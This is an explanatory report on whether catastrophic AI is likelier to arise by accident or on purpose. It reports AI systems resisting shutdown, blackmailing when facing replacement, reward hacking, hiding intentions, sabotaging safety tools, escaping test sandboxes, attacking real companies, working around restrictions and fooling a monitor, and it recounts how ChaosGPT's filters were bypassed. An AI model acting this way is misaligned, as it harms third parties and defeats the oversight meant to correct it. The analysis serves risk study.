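# Whether dangerous AI is more likely to be made by accident or on purpose

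## What counts as an accident and what counts as intent

Many researchers worry that an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe that people would be unable to stop. Such a system might come from people who meant to build something useful and lost control of it, or from someone who wanted the catastrophe. Which of these is more likely is a separate question from how large the total risk is, so someone can think the risk is tiny and still have a firm view about where most of it comes from.

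*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sketches how the first kind of failure could begin. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across most mental work.) A company trains an AI to write code and rewards it each time one of its changes goes into use. The AI learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. Its record looks excellent, so the developers give it more permissions and check it less. It then slips in a flaw that lets it install later code without review. The paper stops there, but the AI could go on to copy itself to machines outside the company, so that the engineers can't shut it down when they try.

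There has already been a weak attempt at the second kind. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, with orders to "destroy humanity." According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the agent, ChaosGPT, collected material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but got no further because it could not plan far ahead, break into computers or spread. A system that can do all of that could be dangerous if somebody gave it the same orders and released it.

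Both stories now end with an AI at large, doing enormous harm, that nobody can switch off. Better training or a more suspicious engineer might have prevented this at the company. Neither would help much against a person who wants the destruction, so in that case it matters more who can get hold of a powerful system in the first place.

### The terms

From here on, a *dangerous AI* is one able to cause a catastrophe that people could not stop or reverse once it began. An *actor* is any person, company, state or group able to build, alter or release a dangerous AI. *Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and a *misaligned* AI pursues something else.

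On the *accidental route*, a dangerous AI arises although the people who built or started it did not want that outcome, however careless they were. On the *deliberate route*, it arises because someone who built, altered or released it wanted it to be destructive or beyond control. Only human wishes count, so if the makers wanted a loyal system and it schemes against them, the scheming is an accident, even though Shah and colleagues describe misalignment as the situation where "the AI is an adversary".

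*Misuse* is harm that people do through an AI that still does what they tell it to do. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI for designing medicines, which researchers changed in 2022 to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. A terrorist could do terrible harm with such a program, but it would stop whenever the terrorist stopped it. The operator of the real ChaosGPT could also have shut it down at any time. Its imagined successor belongs on the deliberate route because nobody can stop it.

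Other writers draw the boundary differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count both bioterrorism and the release of uncontrolled agents as "malicious use", and Shah and colleagues say misuse happens when a user causes harm against the *developer's* intent. The narrower meaning is useful because alignment can reduce one danger while increasing the other, since an AI that reliably follows its user will also follow a murderous user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle some approaches need not.

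The subject also includes two kinds of AI modeled on the brain. *Whole brain emulation* is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A single running copy is an *emulation*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires such a model to reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. A language model trained on somebody's diary does not qualify, because it would probably make up any childhood memory the diary left out. *Brain-based AI* uses principles or data taken from brains without copying any particular person. The report notes that some people hope machines with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

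### Sorting dangers by cause and by responsibility

An early attempt to separate the routes is the matrix that Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, drew up. It has four causes (on purpose, by mistake, environment, independently) and two stages, before and after deployment, which makes eight cells. An example of each cause:

- On purpose, before deployment: a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access sabotages the software.
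- By mistake, before deployment: designers upload the brain of an unvetted person, hoping for a human-friendly machine, and get ordinary greed and envy with far more power behind them.
- Environment, after deployment: a cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly.
- Independently, after deployment: a self-improving AI checks its beliefs against the world and discards its built-in friendliness as a bias.

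Only the first cause clearly belongs to the deliberate route, and the others mostly describe things nobody wanted. That gives six cells for accidents and two for intent, but the count doesn't show which is more likely. Yampolskiy himself thinks malicious design is the most important problem in the field, because a malicious designer can put in every fault that the other causes produce. He concludes that an AI made bad on purpose would be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He may be right about how bad such an AI would be, but his argument leaves open how often anyone would make one.

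The columns also don't always match what people wanted. Yampolskiy lists among the mistakes an AI that the Islamic State designs and builds correctly to enforce its own law. Outsiders would call that system malevolent, but its makers would not consider it a mistake.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, criticize the matrix on different grounds, arguing that it assumes an AI's creators share one intention. When many systems from many companies interact, there may be no "creator's intent" to identify. They therefore sort risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they did it deliberately. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who draw branching trees of possible failures so that every case is covered.

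Critch and Russell's tree has six endings. The first is for harm where no single institution is mainly responsible, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from different companies interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Where one institution is responsible, its AI may have a bigger effect than the makers expected, or a worse one, or the makers may not care about the harm. In the story that illustrates this "willful indifference", a company learns from automated tests that it gains users when its users create problems for each other. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. The last two endings are weaponization by criminals and by states.

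Willful indifference is hard to classify as either accident or intent. An example is a company where nobody wants to hurt the users, but several people know that the company is hurting them.

### The quarrel over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that he expects reckless and negligent deployment by default, as with any unregulated technology whose harms fall on other people. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) He argued that calling the result an "accident" absolves the developers by implying that nobody could have seen it coming, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. He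 later added that he mainly objected to treating the two words as a dichotomy.

Several of the people who replied understood "accident" differently than he did. John Wentworth said he associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually work. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title, and that its report assigned plenty of blame.

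More usefully, Byrnes also set aside the word "accident" and asked whether, if an AGI killed everyone, the people who turned it on had wanted that to happen. He thought the distinction needed a name because newcomers often assume that talk of AI catastrophe is about people who want it, even after he has repeatedly told them that he means people who don't. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

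English usage doesn't settle whether "accident" is the right word. One commenter noted that road-safety people are giving it up because it sounds like an excuse, and another that aviation keeps it for any loss at all. The substantive disagreement is easier to settle, because Krueger and Byrnes were mostly asking different questions. Krueger cares about who is to blame and what pressures make people careless. Byrnes asks what the people involved were trying to bring about, which is the better question for comparing how likely the two routes are. Krueger's concerns are still worth recording separately for each case.

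### Harm with no villain and no malfunction

Krueger preferred the word "structural", which he thought described the large majority of existential risk from AI. The idea comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that discussions of misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Taking a structural view means also examining the earlier incentives and conditions that made that step likely. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. On one account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused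 them.

Their AI example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its rivals. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Krueger objected to calling even this simply an accident, because he found it hard to imagine that the engineers did not realize they were making the car less safe. He is probably right that they realized this, although they did not want anyone to die.

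Structural risk does not work well as a third route alongside accident and intent. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the primer that Krueger recommended, treats structure as a perspective that applies to any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger is "structural". Commercial pressure can lead a company to skimp on safety, which makes accidents more likely, and pressure to publish can put powerful models into the hands of people who mean harm.

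Some catastrophes fit neither "accident" nor "misuse" as people normally use the words. In an example from Byrnes, the generals of Country A tell their AGI to help win a war, accepting that it will kill people in Country B and some bystanders, and the generals of Country B do the same. Each AGI does what its owners asked, and between them they kill everyone, though neither side need have been a "bad actor". Byrnes therefore agreed that accident versus misuse is a bad dichotomy for existential risk, but maintained that there is a "pretty solid" line between an AI doing what its designers intended and an AI doing what they never wanted.

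Krueger also doubted the distinction. He said it would be odd to claim that the designers in the war story intended human extinction, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as "incomplete specifications". A general who says "win" has not said what should happen if winning kills everybody, and may never have considered it. Byrnes conceded that his distinction was not "rock solid", but he regarded such situations as edge cases. He thought that a power-seeking AI killing everyone against its makers' wishes would clearly be an accident.

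Whether the war story counts as misuse or an accident depends on whether the generals could have stopped the fighting. If both machines would have ceased fire on command, neither was out of control, and the case is misuse in the broad sense given above, whether or not there was a villain. If the generals ordered a halt and the fighting went on, or if it moved too fast for any order to matter, the case is an accident, because they had a dangerous AI that none of them wanted.

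### Hard cases, and a rule for them

A rough test for the remaining cases is whether the person would accept a perfect method for controlling the AI if it were offered for free.

Suppose a would-be dictator builds an AI to seize power but fails to align it, and the AI takes over for its own ends. Rob Bensinger counts this as an accident because "it doesn't actually matter what you wanted to do with the AI" if you are completely unable to achieve it. That seems right, since events would unfold much as they would after any other accident. If the AI had obeyed the dictator, the result would have been misuse. He didn't intend to make an uncontrollable AI in either case, so we can't work out how many people would make one on purpose by counting people with terrible aims.

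Another case is a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and goes ahead anyway, for the money or because a rival would otherwise get there first. She would also use the perfect method if it did not slow her down. She does not want the catastrophe, so she is on the accidental route, but it would be unreasonable to class her with someone who was merely unlucky. Krueger has pointed to a legal scale that distinguishes such people, and it is easy to combine with a test based on wishes.

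| Legal term | State of mind | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Deliberate |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Accidental, with the foresight on record |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of it | Accidental, reckless |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | Accidental, negligent |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Accidental |

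The second row is awkward to classify, because a person who is sure that a project will end in disaster and carries on for the salary has not had an "accident" in the ordinary sense. There may be almost no such cases in AI, because hardly anyone can be sure of the outcome, and a person who was sure would usually expect to die too.

The hardest case to classify is someone who frees an AI believing it will be kind. Yampolskiy mentions people who might help a contained AI escape because they think all intelligent beings should be free, and lists them under "on purpose". Hendrycks and colleagues expect some users to grow attached to chatbots and demand autonomy for them, and they discuss this under malicious use, though these users have no malice. Byrnes's question, taken literally, would make this case an accident, since the liberator did not want anybody to die.

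The deliberate route covers anyone who wanted the AI to be destructive *or* beyond control. It therefore includes a liberator who frees an AI in the mistaken belief that it is kind, because she wanted an AI that nobody could restrain, though this is a close call. She would gladly accept a guarantee that the AI was kind, but she would refuse even a perfect method of control because she objects to control itself. A laboratory's defenses against its own errors would also do little to stop her, whereas defenses against saboteurs might. A team that publishes a model for anyone to download, thinking it harmless, belongs to the accidental route because it never wanted an uncontrollable AI.

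Some cases need both kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to smuggle it out of the company. Whether such a case counts as deliberate or accidental depends on what the person who released the AI wanted. It is deliberate if the smuggler wanted the AI loose, and accidental if he took a bribe and expected to keep it under his control.

The rest of this report therefore classifies cases by whether someone sought the outcome, meaning either the destruction or the loss of control, and records recklessness separately. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intended" meant that people had sought a result or merely that they could have predicted it. Under the second reading, nearly every careless developer would count as acting deliberately. The drawback of the first is that it is hard for outsiders to tell what someone wanted. A saboteur has every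 reason to pose as a careless engineer, which makes any count of AI risks by intent less reliable.

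## How a dangerous AI can arise when nobody wants one

In an essay on his blog Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky tells a more general version of the story about the company and its coding AI. He thinks disaster is likely if companies race ahead without special precautions, using roughly today's training methods to build far more capable systems. Several things have to go wrong in sequence for him to be right, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

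### From a flawed score to a catastrophe

Developers train these systems largely by trial and error. The system tries something, gets a score, and adjusts to score higher next time. The score is meant to measure what the developers want, but sometimes it is wrong. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI about a historical question on which he has published a mistaken opinion. The AI gives the correct answer with good evidence, and he marks it down because he feels defensive. This trains the AI to tell him what he already thinks. Such errors matter only if they are consistent, as they are when a judge's pride leads him to mark down answers that contradict him. Random errors slow learning but don't reward any particular bad habit.

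The system then has to learn the wrong rule. It could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to work out what the judge will accept. Both rules score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is wrong, so enough training favors it. A weak system may never find the second rule, because following it takes a good understanding of the judge. A more capable system is more likely to find it, particularly on work that people can't easily check.

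A system that flatters its judge has no obvious reason to seek world domination. But Karnofsky also claims that capable systems will have "aims", in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate. It chose moves by where they led, without needing any feelings about winning. A system that aims at something in the wider world can usually get more of it with more money, computers and influence, and will get less if somebody turns it off. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different aims make the same means useful. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a deadly virus, because people are the main obstacle.

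This is the most demanding part of the story. The system needs an aim that lasts beyond the task at hand and is ambitious enough that it could gain something by going beyond ordinary methods. It also has to be capable enough to act on that aim. Systems that fail might not have such an aim. In early 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked whether failing systems would instead be "a hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. Such a system could cause plenty of accidents, but it would probably be bad at stopping people from switching it off.

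Developers also have to miss the problem. If an AI shopping assistant starts lying to shopkeepers, its makers will probably notice and train it to stop. Karnofsky worries that they will remove only the lies they detect, and that training will reward whatever lies remain. He compares this to spotting a coup, where the people to worry about are the ones hiding their plans. Tests can also miss bad behavior that the AI isn't trying to hide, if nobody tests the situation in which it appears.

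Finally, somebody has to give the system enough access to do great harm, and then fail to revoke that access. Bengio expects armies, and companies fighting over market share, to give their AIs more autonomy because autonomous systems are more effective. If warning signs are ambiguous, a company with a close competitor has a reason to interpret them as harmless.

Suppose that each of these five things (a flawed score, a bad lesson, an ambitious aim, tests that miss that aim, and a deployment nobody can reverse) had an even chance of happening. Catastrophe would then follow about 3% of the time, but if each had a nine in ten chance, it would follow 59% of the time. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore produce very different estimates of the overall risk, and Karnofsky mentions estimates of the risk from misaligned AI that run from about 1% to about 99%. The five are also not independent,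 because the same capability that lets a system work out what its judge wants to hear would help it behave well during tests and resist being turned off.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan had an exchange on the blog EconLog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky had listed four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied.

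1. Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed that they are not automatically nice and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.
2. An AI does not have to hate people to hurt them. One that only maximizes paperclips could use our atoms, and it would have reason to gather resources and appear friendly until it was nearly sure of winning. Caplan wrote "Agree."
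3. AIs may gain capability very quickly, or end up far ahead of people. Caplan disagreed, "at least in spirit". He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about this, and he said he would be grateful for self-driving cars before his younger son could drive, ten years later. He also complained that a "possibility" means little without a probability and a date.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Caplan disagreed.

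Caplan objected to the conclusion because no species, including humanity, is automatically nice. He argued that Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise to reach it, such as that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice". Caplan found that premise plausible, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose." He considered this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A bigger role for AI in nuclear politics made him a little less worried, given the part that human error and passion have played there.

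In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted that only probabilities matter but would not name a year, because he thought nobody has good knowledge of when AGI will arrive. He said his own plans seemed to assume it would take 8 to 40 years. He added that he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years after an AI could pass for human in any hour-long conversation. He then asked whether Caplan meant that a paperclip maximizer would not be dangerous even if it was smarter than us, that it would be harmless at around human intelligence and was unlikely to get much smarter, or that AIs that bad were improbable unless governments made them on purpose.

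A reader called John pointed out that Caplan had quickly agreed to the paperclip statement, which seemed to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, even without a malevolent government.

John had a point, but Caplan could accept the paperclip statement and still think that ordinary developers would hardly ever produce a goal like that, because the statement only describes what an AI would do if it had one. The statement that intelligence can serve any goal doesn't rule out this reply either. It only means that bad goals are possible, and Caplan was right that this is a weak reason to worry. None of the four statements covers how often training goes wrong. By using the word "only", Caplan implied that it almost never does for anyone who isn't trying to make a dangerous AI, but he gave no argument for this.

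Another reader, roystgnr, thought it strange to overlook bugs, since every large program ever written has had them. He had fixed many himself, always by restarting the machine and restoring from a backup, but noted that the universe can't be restarted or restored. This is a fair point about how serious a bug could be, but weaker evidence of how often bugs would produce a dangerous AI, because most bugs make a program fail, and a dangerous AI has to be competent at the wrong thing. A third commenter gave each of Yudkowsky's statements a 50% chance of being true, multiplied the probabilities to get about 6%, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about, though a 6% chance of a "world destroying super-intelligence" is worth worrying about.

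The disagreement over rapid progress only partly bears on whether dangerous AI is more likely to come from accident or intent. If AIs never get far ahead of people, an un-nice AI is less dangerous whether it arose by accident or a government wanted it. Caplan's doubts about rapid progress therefore explain why he was calm, but not why he expected governments to be the only source of trouble. Slow progress does help his case by giving developers time to find and fix faults they don't want, whereas a government that wants an un-nice AI won't fix it. His position therefore depends on whether training often produces aims that nobody chose, and on whether those aims become apparent while the system is still weak. In 2016 there was little direct evidence on either question.

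### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training can produce very unpleasant behavior that was not in the training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When the team then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

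The rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20% on eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The controls are more impressive than the rates. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes. Apparently the flawed code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the answers wronged the user.

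Betley's team chose the bad code deliberately, so someone could object that no sensible developer would do this. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried other kinds of training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to get money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wrong advice about health, law and several other subjects had similar effects, and correct advice did not. Rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, also had similar effects.

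The results were milder when the training looked more like real product development. When Wang's team trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 had a worse result, close to the story of the coding company. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a model that Anthropic trained on real coding environments used in developing its AI, Claude. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so.

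Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models twice each. Only two, both very large, showed it both times. They had models complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One of the two large models wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

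However, size may not be the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen training sets with harmless controls, reports no clear relationship with size. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, up from under 5% before. Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code, and the reason may simply be how researchers generate the examples.

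Some of the lower figures are questionable. In *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences gave "misaligned" answers 5.9% of the time, about the rate others had reported for malicious data. A small percentage is weak evidence unless a matched control is near zero. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce emergent misalignment, but it depended on trivial features of the data, including answer length. These findings don't explain away a jump from 5% to 40%, but they suggest that the effect is too inconsistent to be a basis for estimating how often accidents would happen.

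Developers can also sometimes prevent or reverse emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so in five of seven cases stopping training early prevented this while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They call emergent misalignment an avoidable training artifact. Wang and colleagues removed it by training on about 200 harmless examples.

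Training a misaligned model on harmless examples can appear to fix it when it hasn't. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned models up to 10,000 such examples and got clean results on the standard questions, but the bad behavior came back when the prompts looked like coding tasks. Mixing good data with the bad had the same weakness. A GPT-4o trained on nine parts insecure code to one part ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. They trained another model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A model can therefore pass a safety test without any deception if the test leaves out the context that triggers the bad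 behavior.

These experiments are strong evidence that bad dispositions can arise without anyone wanting them. They are much weaker evidence about whether such dispositions come with ambitious aims, because a model can write about murder without planning one. Tests in which a model can act are more relevant to that question. In simulations of office work in 2025, Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between goals, The Jerusalem Post reported. Other companies' models behaved similarly. In one version of the simulation, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death, though Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025). The tests show that threatening a model's continued operation can change what it does, but the 96% rate is not an estimate of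 how often that would happen in a real office, because researchers designed the scenarios to provoke bad behavior.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which it had. A later search found a fourth.

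All four incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As Anthropic described in September, one model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it recognized that the accounts were real, though in most reruns it continued.

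Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that everything was a simulation, but later decided that this was too generous. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with added clues that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm and mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed this to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. A system would behave this way if it had learned to finish the exercise but not to stay within the limits its makers wanted.

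The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In this case, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access.

The cases Anthropic reported on October 9 were milder, and some came from everyday internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on other people's servers, reaching data behind a fee or an access restriction, and submitting forms it should not have submitted. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behavior to "persistence",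 meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The false tip doesn't fit that description very well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions ruled out logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. The site flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months.

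We can't derive a general accident rate from these incidents, because the rate depends on the opportunities the systems had. Three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while 9 in AISI's 43 runs is about one in five. The rates differ mainly because AISI was running hacking exercises with an open internet connection and the usual safeguards off, and most of Anthropic's runs never came close to that situation. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as bad, which is reassuring, but its first search had missed an incident and the count may still be incomplete. To estimate the chance that one developer produces a dangerous AI by accident in a given period, we would need to know how often capable systems will have such opportunities in the future, which nobody knows.

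None of these systems was a dangerous AI in the sense used here. They lacked the ambitious, lasting aim that a takeover requires, people could end the runs, and the damage was limited. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. Still, a leading laboratory that was looking for misaligned behavior trained models that broke into real companies, and its tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious. Nobody at Anthropic wanted that. This is better evidence against Caplan's "only" than anything available in 2016.

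### Why accidents might be rare anyway

Developers have every reason to avoid a catastrophe, which would ruin them and probably kill them. A saboteur inside a company has to evade colleagues, whereas an accident has to occur despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. In response to the incidents of 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a monitor that blocks attempted escapes as they happen. Roystgnr once hoped that AI would turn out like the Y2K computer bug, a serious problem that caused little harm because everybody with something to lose spent years fixing it.

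He had already given up that hope by 2016, because too many AI researchers didn't take the problem seriously. Many more do now, but another commenter on Caplan's post noted a remaining difference from Y2K, where programmers knew what the fault was and exactly when it would strike. Competition also weakens the incentive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed or paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping. And a company that fears disaster will still fix only the dangers it can see.

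A better argument, which some evidence supports, is that the dangers will be visible because faults turn up in weak systems first. Anthropic says it has eliminated the blackmail behavior from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In 2025 Anthropic also published its case that its models at the time posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

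Thirty percent is still a lot, and new faults keep turning up. In later simulations of agents at work, Anthropic found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. One of its monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. So far developers have survived every fault they discovered, which has given them the chance to learn from each one. But some faults may not show up early. Trying to seize control only helps a system that might succeed, so a weaker system with the same aim would have reason to behave well. In 2016 Caplan accepted that such an AI would hide its aims until it was nearly certain of victory.

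The remaining argument is that language models learn human norms as well as grammar from human writing, so an aim as alien as maximizing paperclips would be unlikely. (The AI writer Jacob Cannell similarly thinks that brain-like learners are unlikely to end up with bad aims.) Research on emergent misalignment partly supports the argument about human writing. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona", and suppressing it reduced the model's bad behavior. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in some models' written reasoning. If a misaligned model is mostly playing a villain role learned from human writing, developers may be able to detect the role and train the model out of it.

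Human writing contains many villains. Gulf News reported that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Human norms also don't rule out the behavior of Mythos 5, which resembled an employee who badly wants to finish a job and keeps finding reasons why the rules don't apply. Such a model is less alien than a paperclip maximizer, but it could still be dangerous if it were much more capable. Anthropic looked for the origin of this habit in its models' training and found no single root cause, although adding more alignment exercises made it less common.

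## Who would build a dangerous AI on purpose, and what they would need

Making a dangerous AI by accident takes a series of mistakes, such as training it on a flawed score or overlooking a hidden aim. Most of those mistakes are unnecessary if someone wants an AI that is destructive or beyond control. But such a person has to exist, get hold of a powerful system, and get past everyone who would object.

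The chance that one actor manages this in a given period is the product of four chances:

- *Motive*: the actor wants the destruction or the loss of control, and wants it enough to try.
- *Access*: an actor with that motive can build, steal or download a capable enough system.
- *Evasion*: nobody stops the attempt in time, whether colleagues, the company that runs the system, the police or other people's AIs.
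- *Result*: the AI does what the actor hoped, instead of breaking down or turning out harmless.

Each probability assumes the earlier conditions are met, so the probability of access is the chance that someone with the motive also has access. If people who want AI to replace us are unusually common at AI companies, multiplying averages for the whole population will give too low an estimate.

Some invented numbers show how much access matters. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the motive, that one in 1,000 of those has access, that evasion succeeds half the time, and that half of the successful evasions lead to the intended result. The rate is then one in 400 million people. If anyone could download a capable enough system, and the other numbers stayed the same, the rate would be one in 400,000, which would mean many cases in a large population.

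The evidence on motive, access, evasion and the result is uneven. There is a record of motive, because many people have shown that they want terrible things. Access depends on prices and on what companies release, and both change within months. The evidence on evasion comes from much weaker systems, and nobody has tested the result.

### Most of the usual suspects want obedience

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) list eleven kinds of people and organizations that might create a malevolent AI, and they expect attempts to be common. But six of the eleven want a tool that does what they tell it to do, so any harm it caused would be misuse or, if they lost control of it, an accident. Armies and governments want dominance, corporations want a monopoly, and "villains" want to take over the world. Hackers are mostly after information or money, and criminals want a system that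 takes the risks and the blame for them.

If either of two other groups caused a disaster, it would probably also be by accident. People who deny that AI is risky might recklessly skip precautions to prove their point, but they don't expect a disaster. Unethical safety researchers might build a faulty AI to justify their funding, but they would only want to cause a scare, because they need their funders to survive.

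The remaining candidates for building a dangerous AI on purpose are doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in history, and depressed people seeking "suicide by AI". The last group is doubtful, since most people who want to die don't want to kill everyone else.

Yampolskiy's World Economic Forum article, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, repeats the list without the villains and the depressed. It calls a spontaneous machine rebellion perhaps the least likely danger and puts deliberate action first among the "much more likely causes", ahead of engineering mistakes, but gives no figures. The joint paper argues by analogy that people will build harmful AI on purpose, as they already do with computer viruses. This is good evidence that some people will build harmful AI, but weaker evidence that they will build uncontrollable AI, because a thief who writes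 a virus wants it to send the stolen data to him.

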